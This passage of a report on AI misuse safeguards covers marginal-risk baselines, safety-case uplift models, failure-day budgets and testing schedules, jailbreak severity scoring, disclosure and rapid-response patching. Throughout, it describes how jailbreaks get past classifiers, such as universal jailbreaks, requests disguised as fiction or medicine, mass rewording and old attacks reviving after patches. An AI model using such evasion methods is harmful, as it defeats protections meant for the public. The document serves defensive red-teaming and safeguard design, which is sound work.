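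A harder problem is that small increases in risk can add up across releases, even if every measurement is right. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each release adds 1 unit of risk beyond what was already available. Every release meets the illustrative tolerance, but the total rises by 20 units a year, as much as the original model would have added with no safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

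Marginal risk can also make a very dangerous developer look harmless. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply proposed three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If those are risks of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so each can say that it adds only about 3 percentage points. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

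The alternative is a fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how much harm would occur without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. A competitor's release can't loosen a target set this way. But a developer may keep refusing to give defenders help that attackers can get elsewhere for free. Historical rates from before language models also become less useful as they age.

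Whether to tolerate more leakage depends on why the baseline moved. Log4Shell became less dangerous because defenders learned to detect it, so the total risk from that flaw fell along with the marginal risk. When GLM-5.3 came out, attackers gained an ability and defenders had to catch up. Both events reduced the harm that a leak from a closed model adds, but only the first is a good reason to relax the target. If a developer relaxes it in the second case, attackers get another source of help, perhaps an easier one to use, before defenders have adapted.

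The illustrative developer could therefore record both figures. It would set its control target against a fixed baseline, tighten the target whenever the capability test shows a gain, and loosen it only on evidence that the harm itself has become less likely or less severe. It would use the comparison with current models for narrower decisions, such as which leaks to fix first or whether to let users look for a type of flaw that any free model can find. Each of these decisions should cover only the task the developer has tested. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so a free model's skill at hacking does not justify relaxing biology safeguards.

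## Working out how quickly a failure must be found and fixed

A control target specifies how well safeguards must work, but not how long they can be out of action before the year's risk exceeds the tolerance. If they fail the day after a test, the model stays exposed until somebody notices and engineers repair them. How much exposure the developer can accept depends largely on how quickly an attacker can turn a working jailbreak into harm.

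In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work out how quickly a safeguard failure must be found and fixed when the harm takes weeks or months to prepare. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards.

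### How long safeguards delay an attacker

Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need for one route to harm. Members of a red team try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person has succeeded with over time. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a "safeguard evasion cost" curve for each person, showing how long it takes to get any number of requests past the safeguards.

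The attacker in this safety case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. To avoid underestimating the risk, the developer hires more skilled red-teamers and gives them at least as many resources. The red-teamers can reword or split up requests, start with the easiest ones, and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They earn a bonus for success and own no shares in the company. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, so that nobody gets bored and stops trying.

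Banning the red team's accounts would slow the test down and make its results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. When it would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and adds a time penalty instead. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks.

The hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could rush through the whole set of requests before the next update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. So during the test, the developer also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests. It then combines the individual curves and extrapolates them into a single trend.

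### From delay to risk

A second step, the uplift model, converts the delay into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage from each success (D), and how much time attackers are willing to invest, as a distribution f(t). They also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The yearly risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times. Only p(t) differs between the three scenarios that the model compares: no assistant (p_none), an assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and an assistant with them (p_post). The risk that the safeguarded assistant adds is:

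U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre, although its definitions call for p_none. This looks like a slip, since the printed formula would make any safeguarded assistant appear to add no risk, or even to reduce it. With p_none in the formula, U is the residual risk and R_pre − R_none is the pre-mitigation risk, so leakage is U ÷ (R_pre − R_none).

The red team's results enter through p_post:

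p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the number of days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later.

Suppose a novice who makes 3 requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 30 days, or 90 requests. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days to reach the same 10%. If half of attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 90, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by nine-tenths, even though a determined person can still jailbreak the model.

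The model assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks and that a fixed number of independent attempts are spread evenly over the year. It also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that safeguards don't change which requests novices make or their order, and that novices gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

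That is harder for some assumptions than for others. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried otherwise, and a capable assistant could make each attack more damaging as well as quicker to prepare. The developer can account for both by raising a and D, but has little evidence of how far to raise them.

### The one-month grace period

The hypothetical developer follows three policies:

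- Before launch, it tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, and deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- While people are using the model, it keeps testing the safeguards continuously.
- If a test predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

The month is the grace period, the time a developer allows itself between noticing a safeguard failure and correcting it. Clymer and colleagues check whether it is short enough by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. In the simulation, attackers start at random times and make slow progress while the safeguards work. Then a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue faster. Clymer and colleagues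 assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when.

Risk rises gradually, because an attempt to cause harm takes time even with the model's full help. In the paper's example, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month grace period is enough. But the three months must cover detection as well as repair. If repair takes the full month, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. A developer that takes ten weeks to notice will miss the deadline, even if it finishes the repair within the grace period.

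The three-month figure comes from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, so neither number is a recommendation. They write that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

The safety case also requires the developer to estimate how high risk would climb over the next month if every safeguard stopped working today, and to keep that estimate below the threshold. This test is stricter than checking whether today's risk is acceptable, and other developers could adopt it without the rest of the model.

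### A budget of failure days

For harms that need no preparation time, a developer can use a simpler method and count the days when the safeguards aren't working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long dealt with a similar problem, since a nuclear power plant needs a limit on how long a safety component may be out of service and a schedule for testing it. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) gives guidance on using risk estimates to evaluate changes to these limits and schedules, which an earlier version called allowed outage times and surveillance test intervals.

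The illustrative model adds 20 units of expected harm a year with no safeguards and 0.4 with safeguards that leak 2%, against a tolerance of 1. If the safeguards fail completely for a fraction x of the year, the model stays within its tolerance as long as:

20x + 0.4(1 − x) ≤ 1

This gives x ≤ 0.6 ÷ 19.6, or about 3.1% of the year. The developer can afford about 11 days of complete failure.

If complete failures happen twice a year, the budget allows about 5.6 days for each one. Patching takes two days, which leaves about 3.6 days to find the failure. When a failure starts at a random moment, the next test is half a testing interval away on average, so the developer has to test about once a week. The table shows the result for other intervals.

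| Testing interval (illustrative) | Average days of failure a year | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 5 | 0.67 |
| Every week | 11 | 0.99 |
| Every 30 days | 34 | 2.2 |
| Every 90 days | 94 | 5.4 |

Testing every 90 days would leave residual risk at more than five times the tolerance, even though the safeguards would work as designed for about three-quarters of the year. Weekly testing would only just meet the tolerance, leaving no margin for any other problem.

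The budget treats the tolerance as a total for the year. During a failure, risk runs at 20 units a year, or 20 times the tolerance. A regulator that wanted risk to stay below the limit "at all times", as Campos and colleagues do, might not accept any failure days. An annual total is more practical, since no developer can promise that its safeguards will never fail. But a developer that uses an annual total should say so when it publishes its tolerance, because it allows much more risk during a failure than a limit that applies at all times.

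### Calendar, event-driven and continuous testing

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that before launch, developers plan regular reassessments, and that they evaluate this plan along with the test results when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. The plan can set dates for reassessment, list events that trigger it, or use continuous testing.

Testing on a fixed schedule is easy to budget for and easy for outsiders to check, and nobody has to decide whether a change was important enough to justify a test. But failures can go undetected between tests. A thorough review every three to six months, which is how often Anthropic expected to publish its risk reports, can examine a safety argument in depth but would find most failures far too late to meet the 11-day budget.

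Event-driven testing is best for failures the developer causes. AISI lists significant system changes as a reason to test again, including new tools and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). If one of the two yearly failures in the example comes from a faulty update, and a test right after the update catches it, that failure lasts only the two days needed to repair it. The developer can then test for the other failure every two weeks instead of every week.

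AISI's list also includes outside developments, such as new ways to get round safeguards. These are harder to use as triggers because the developer has to hear about them first, and attackers may keep a jailbreak private.

Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, in which a red team continues its search for months and watches the forums and black markets that attackers use. Their main reason is that a developer that tests only periodically has to extrapolate the evasion curves until the next test, which they consider difficult to do well. A new jailbreak can also suddenly make the last curve useless. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that the number of people trying to evade the safeguards and the number of methods for doing so both grow after launch.

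A bounty programme can supply part of this testing, and Anthropic has a standing one for possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a programme shortens the time to detection only if somebody acts on the reports. A researcher who described several jailbreaks in July 2026 says that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about them, according to iGuRu.gr, but this complaint is unconfirmed.

A practical problem with continuous testing is that red-teamers will eventually receive requests they have already fulfilled, and it is easier to extract an answer from a model if you know what it should look like. In their main safety case, Clymer and colleagues don't tell testers the answers, but they list giving everyone the answers from the start as an alternative. This would overstate the risk, but testers who had seen a request before would no longer have an advantage.

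Tests also need to be varied as well as frequent, because running a test more often doesn't help if it can't detect the failure. The half-interval rule works for failures that any test would catch, such as a classifier that somebody has switched off. If each test has only an even chance of detecting the failure, the average wait is one and a half intervals, and the developer in the example has to test every 2.4 days instead of every week.

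*AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* describes software that combines over 60 common jailbreaks and tries them at scale, which makes it suitable for a daily or weekly check. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything it tried. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI's experts, who had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, also broke Fable 5 within hours in single-turn conversations and within days in longer agent tasks. An automated check of known attacks could have run every hour without finding any of the experts' jailbreaks.

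Who does the searching therefore matters as much as how often they search. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. He also doubted that AISI is close to the limit of what a searcher could find.

The developer in this example needs all three kinds of testing: automated checks on a fixed schedule, an extra test with every change, and people continually looking for new attacks.

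### Slow repairs and fast attacks

Two days is a reasonable time to repair some failures, but others need far longer. Government testers once found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's standard methods didn't detect them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic also spent several weeks rewriting the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, though mainly to make a deliberately broad classifier more precise.

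If repairs in the example took three weeks, two failures a year would mean 42 days of exposure and residual risk of about 2.7, even if the developer noticed each failure immediately. More testing wouldn't reduce that exposure, so the developer needs a temporary measure that it can put in place within two days while it works on the proper repair. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A developer could keep a similarly broad classifier ready for emergencies and accept that it will block many harmless requests for a while. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before launch, which would show whether two days is realistic.

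Some attacks happen too fast for any repair to stop them. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem, and their model excludes them by assuming that each attempt takes at least two weeks. Hacking is the most likely example. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers operate faster and with fewer resources throughout an attack.

The failure-days budget covers fast harms, but it assumes that they are spread evenly over the failure. On an average day without safeguards, the illustrative model adds about 0.055 units of harm. If someone posts a universal jailbreak and ten times the usual number of attackers rush to use it, the first day adds 0.55 units, nearly all of the 0.6 that the developer has to spare for the year. Even daily testing would be useless against such a rush. The developer needs safeguards that don't all fail to the same jailbreak,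 or an automatic way to cut off access before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

Developers have more time to fix a jailbreak while it is private, since few people can use it. The most important time limit starts when the jailbreak begins to spread. In 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to get from Reddit or Discord to prompt-sharing websites, so a developer watching those platforms would often have had about three weeks' warning. Jailbreaks may spread faster now.

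### Failures that hide themselves

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports a safeguard failure that lasted eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

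The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Searching the records of flagged conversations would not have revealed the failure, because the system wasn't logging those conversations. A budget that multiplies the chance that blocking fails by the chance that monitoring fails would badly underestimate this risk, because the two chances are not independent if one setting controls both.

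Anthropic later had a model screen every message people had sent. Staff read the 62 suspicious transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but also says that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. The second conclusion matters more for setting a testing schedule. In the illustrative example, a product that ran without safeguards for eleven months would use up the whole year's budget if it carried just over 3% of the pre-mitigation risk.

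In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. The response would look excellent if the grace period were measured from the moment Anthropic noticed the problem. Developers should record when each failure began as well as when they found it, and compare the whole period with the budget.

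Daily test requests through every product, including platforms for contractors, could catch failures like these, as long as the checks don't depend on the logs or settings of the system they are checking.

Several models can also fail at the same time. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading systems. If one attack breaks four of a developer's models on the same day, the same engineers have to repair all four, and a two-day repair may take a week.

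### How many failures to expect

How often the developer must test depends heavily on the illustrative figure of two failures a year. With one failure a year, the developer could test every 18 days. With four, it would have to test about every day and a half. With six, repairs alone would take 12 days, and no testing schedule would be frequent enough.

A new developer has little evidence for choosing between these figures. If failures are independent and the developer sees none in its first year, the true rate could still be as high as 3 a year, at 95% confidence. If it sees two, the rate could be as high as about 6. So a developer that predicted two failures and saw exactly two might still be unable to rule out a rate that its budget can't cover.

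Even if the average of two failures a year is right, about a third of years will have three or more if failures arrive at random. Under weekly testing, three failures of average length would bring residual risk to about 1.3. A developer that wants to stay within its tolerance in most years, not just on average, has to test more often than the basic calculation suggests.

Red-team results from before launch are less informative than they seem. CNAS reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, outsiders could still find up to about 18 universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours of equally skilled work. AISI's automated method arrived the next month, so that estimate would soon have been out of date.

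The developer also has to define a failure. For the budget, a failure should begin when the attackers named in the control target can obtain a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that only a government tester knows adds almost nothing to leakage, and if the developer counted every one that an AISI expert can find, most models would count as failing from launch day and the budget would be meaningless. The date when attackers could first obtain a jailbreak is harder to establish than the date when a tester found it, and a developer under pressure will be tempted to choose a late one. If the developer doesn't know the date, it should use the earliest sign of the jailbreak in its stored conversations or on public forums.

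The developer should plan for the upper end of the range until it has several years of data. After a first year with no failures, that would mean planning for three a year and testing about twice a week.

### Keeping false alarms rare

Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations built on too many conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf". Frequent testing increases that risk. Safeguards that leak 2% of attempts, as intended, still fail the illustrative 300-attempt launch test about 15% of the time by chance. A developer that ran the test weekly would get about eight false alarms a year and only two real ones. Staff would soon assume that alarms were false, and real failures would last longer.

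Large and small failures should be tested for differently. A complete collapse is easy to detect, so a daily test of 20 varied attempts to get past the safeguards is enough, with an alarm if at least 5 succeed. Safeguards that let through 2% of attempts would trigger the alarm about once in 70 years, while those that let through half would trigger it more than 99% of the time. If the rate rose to 20%, each day's test would have about a 37% chance of triggering the alarm, so the developer would usually find out within a few days.

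The small test would usually take weeks to detect a rise to 8% leakage, but the developer has more time to find this failure because the model adds risk at 1.6 units a year instead of 20. Suppose the developer has two collapses and two of these smaller failures a year, and finds the collapses with daily tests. The collapses use up about 0.27 of the 0.6 units it has to spare, which leaves enough for about 50 days of each smaller failure. The developer can therefore run the larger, 300-attempt test about every three months, which would give a false alarm about once every 20 months.

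## Ranking and patching reported jailbreaks

The illustrative developer assumed when planning its testing that a repair takes two days. In that time, its staff have to confirm that a reported jailbreak works, decide how urgent it is, limit the damage, retrain the safeguards, and check that the new version hasn't created other problems. They can't start until they know about the jailbreak, which often depends on someone outside the developer being able to report it.

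### Receiving and reproducing a report

According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

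OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern biological and chemical weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay participants, but anyone can join without signing such an agreement, and participants may also warn other affected companies.

When a report arrives, staff try to reproduce the jailbreak on the current system. They need more than a few attempts, since a jailbreak that works 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row and about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row. They should also try it on the developer's other products and models, which the reporter may not have tested.

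Staff then have to judge whether the answer is dangerous. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an automated check for a bounty programme. Software looks for the elements a dangerous answer would contain, and the programme accepts answers that score at least 70%. This is quick and consistent, but an answer can mention every expected element and still be wrong. In serious cases, an expert should read the answers.

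### Anthropic's severity scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff score each jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get its level.

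| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output so unreliable that only an expert could tell which parts work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort someone who has the method needs to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries |
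| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however public or easy to use it is. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a well-known attack on databases), taken from common tutorials, as CJS-0. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

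Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents the same multiple of harm on every axis. Breadth and ease should multiply an attacker's gain, and adding points on such a scale has the same effect as multiplying. But nobody has shown that a point of discoverability increases harm as much as a point of capability gain.

Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no repair is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unrepaired ones. This rule stops a manager from overruling an embarrassing result, but a company could still score the axes too low. The temptation to do so is greatest for capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment. Honest graders could easily disagree on that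 score, because they have to decide which existing tools to compare the output with and whether it "significantly accelerates" an expert or only saves a little effort.

The level can also change over time. A jailbreak reported in confidence may score zero for discoverability, then the maximum later that day if somebody posts it. The developer should therefore regrade every open case when a method leaks. Regrading can also lower the level, if common tools now provide what the jailbreak does.

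To use the scale for patching, a developer needs to set a deadline for each level. Suppose each level is three times as serious as the one below. CJS-4 is then 27 times as serious as CJS-1, so a one-hour delay on a CJS-4 jailbreak matters as much as a 27-hour delay on a CJS-1 jailbreak. The developer might require containment within 4 hours for CJS-4 and one day for CJS-3, and leave CJS-1 for the next routine retraining.

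Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other companies to help extend it to biology and other catastrophic risks. They mainly object that developers grade their own failures, often by secret criteria, while advertising how well their models resist attack. They propose public criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

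Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a reasonable start but expects them to repeat the problems of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US government agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the score didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced those deadlines with a decision framework that includes such factors. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A developer can partly correct for this by searching its stored conversations for signs that a jailbreak is in use. If attackers are already using a CJS-2 jailbreak and nobody seems to be using a CJS-3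 one, it may be right to repair the CJS-2 one first.

Resilient Cyber also argues that companies shouldn't own the scale used to assess their own models, and suggests merging it with a scoring system from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The article's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, but the concern about ownership is still reasonable.

The same jailbreaks can rank differently on other scales. 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on its flexibility across subjects, and 30% on how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every company's models therefore scores higher. It could score lower on Anthropic's scale, because attackers gain less from any one model when they can get the same output elsewhere.

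The industry may be converging on a scale similar to Anthropic's. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale would save each company from inventing its own, but the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the scale would still belong to the companies being graded.

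### Containment and rapid response

For a serious jailbreak, the developer needs a temporary measure until the proper repair is ready. The developer can make a classifier stricter, block the most recognisable part of the jailbreak, or send suspicious requests to a weaker model. Suppose the developer in the example needs 48 hours for the repair but has a crude block working after 4 hours, which stops 90% of attempts to use the jailbreak. The remaining 44 hours then add as much risk as 4.4 hours without the block, so the repair uses about 8 hours of the failure budget instead of 48.

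The proper repair usually means retraining or adjusting a classifier. The developer may have only one or two examples to train on, while attackers will soon be trying hundreds of rewordings. Rapid response is a method for closing that gap:

1. Staff give the observed jailbreaks to a language model, which writes many similar ones with different wordings and different harmful requests.
2. They mix these with harmless prompts, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything written in the same style.
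3. They retrain or adjust the classifier on the mixture.
4. They test it on attacks that were not in the training data.

Peng and colleagues studied this method in *Rapid Response* (2024) and called its first step jailbreak proliferation. This step resembles automated red teaming, but its aim is to produce close variants of a known attack rather than new kinds of attack.

They compared five ways of using the variants. The first fine-tuned a language model that screens requests. The second trained a much simpler statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The third left the screening model unchanged but showed it the five most similar known attacks or variants each time it judged a request. The fourth used text-pattern filters, and the fifth added a defensive instruction to the user's prompt.

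Fine-tuning worked best. After the researchers had seen one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut attackers' success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on attacks that differed more from the examples. If an attack originally succeeded 24% of the time, those reductions would bring its success rate below 0.1% and 1.6%, respectively. The results depended heavily on the quality of the model that wrote the variants and on the number of variants.

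The third approach may also be useful in emergencies because it needs no training. A developer could add a new jailbreak and its variants to the list of examples within minutes, then fine-tune the classifier later. These approaches complement the weekly retraining in *JailbreaksOverTime*, which kept a classifier current as attacks changed slowly but would leave a sudden new technique working for up to a week.

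These results are from 2024 and reflect the models and attacks of that time. By 2026, the best-defended products were clearly harder to break with known techniques. Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Resilient Cyber reports that CAISI verified this result. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that usually got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, failed against safeguarded Claude models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI needed less than $300 to break either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same tests did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though AISI's experts broke both.

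Developers have also changed how they produce training data. Anthropic now starts from what it calls a constitution, a set of written rules for what a classifier should block and allow. Staff revise the rules, generate new training data from them, and retrain the classifier. This method can train a classifier on a forbidden subject before any attack occurs, whereas rapid response needs at least one example of an attack.

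Google has said that repairing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found. Both may be right about different systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also report that combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A team that repaired 200 of these one by one, at two days each, would need more than a year. Blocking whole classes at once would shorten that only if most of the 200 were variants of a few ideas. Otherwise, patches would achieve little and the developer would need stronger safeguards.

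No patch will prevent all future jailbreaks, but a developer can make the next one take longer to find. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### How patches go wrong

Some patches block little more than the wording in the report. The developer may not notice, because the share of variants a patch blocks depends on who wrote them. If one language model wrote both the examples used to train a classifier and those used to test it, the classifier may have learned that model's writing habits. In *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, the security company F5 compares how well guardrails do on public and private test prompts, and suspects that many are overfitted to the public data. A patch might block 99% of machine-written variants but only 80%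 of those written by a person who understands why the jailbreak works. The person who reported the jailbreak is often the best one to test the patch.

Even if a patch really blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts, someone who tries hundreds of variants can still get through, so the patch depends on account bans or rate limits to prevent that many attempts.

Other patches block harmless work. Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while writing about them, and the product switched him to an older model. Small increases in blocking can add up to a problem that no single decision caused. If the illustrative developer handles a million harmless requests a day and blocks 0.1% of them, it blocks 1,000. A patch that adds 0.02 percentage points blocks another 200, and twenty such patches bring the total to 5,000 a day.

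The developer can measure the effect by running the old and new versions on the same sample of harmless requests. In a sample of 10,000, a patch of that size would block only about 2 more requests, which is easy to miss. In a sample of 100,000, it would block about 20 more, few enough for staff to read them all. Reading them helps staff notice when a patch affects one group far more than the average user. For example, a patch against jailbreaks disguised as fiction may barely affect most users but make the product useless for crime novelists.

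A patch can also make older jailbreaks work again. Retraining changes the scores of all prompts, including those unrelated to the new jailbreak. If more harmless prompts now get suspicious scores, engineers may raise the blocking threshold to compensate, and old attacks that used to score just above the old threshold will get through.

The overall score on a replay suite can improve even when the new version misses attacks that the previous one blocked. Suppose the suite contains 2,000 old attacks, of which the previous version missed 20 and the new one misses 15. If the previous version blocked 10 of those 15, anyone who saved one of those 10 can use it again. The developer should therefore compare the results attack by attack and investigate each one that has started working again.

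New models need the same check. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Running the known prompt before release could have revealed the problem.

### Releasing a patch and checking live traffic

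Before switching to the new classifier, the developer can have it score live requests without blocking any, while the temporary block stays in place. A few hours of scoring will show whether it would block harmless requests that the test sample didn't include. The developer can then use it on a small share of traffic and, if no problems appear, on the rest. For the most severe jailbreaks, the developer may reasonably skip the gradual release, provided it can return to the old classifier within minutes.

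After releasing the patch, staff search real conversations for the technique. Suppose they had been finding 40 attempts a day. On the first day after the patch, the classifier blocks 36 of 40, or 90%, compared with 99% in the laboratory. The 4 that got through are the best material for the next round of training. A week later, staff find only 5 attempts a day. Most users may have given up, or they may have moved to a variant the search misses, so staff should check what the same accounts are doing now.

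The developer should also ask the original reporter to retry the jailbreak before it closes the case, since this takes little effort and may show that the patch didn't work.

### Loosening a safeguard

Developers also change safeguards to block less. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then help many more people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms, and could give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks.

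Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful biology and dual-use research. The announcement does not include a miss rate for the old or the new classifier, or results from people trying to jailbreak the new one.

The 85% drop in fallbacks is almost no evidence of whether the new classifier still catches serious misuse, because such misuse is too rare to noticeably affect the total. Suppose the old classifier diverted 100,000 requests a week, including 20 serious attempts at misuse, and the new one diverts about 15,000. If the new one catches only 10 of those 20 attempts instead of all of them, the drop in fallbacks changes by only 0.01 percentage points.

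The update may well have weakened protection only slightly. Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, whereas a better classifier can reduce both, and Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company about the new rules. But the same announcement warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which is the main reason for caution. Disguising a request as routine medicine was of little use while Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology, but it might work now that the model allows much more medicine. Some older jailbreaks may also have failed only because they mentioned biology, so they might work now too.

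Loosening therefore requires the same tests as a patch, with more emphasis on misses. The illustrative developer could run 300 harmful attempts through both versions, including many disguised as requests of the kinds the new version allows. If the new version blocks everything the old one blocked, then by the 3/n rule the added failure rate is at most about 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence. A developer with 2% leakage and a 5% ceiling could accept that, but with 4.5% leakage it would need a larger test or a smaller change.

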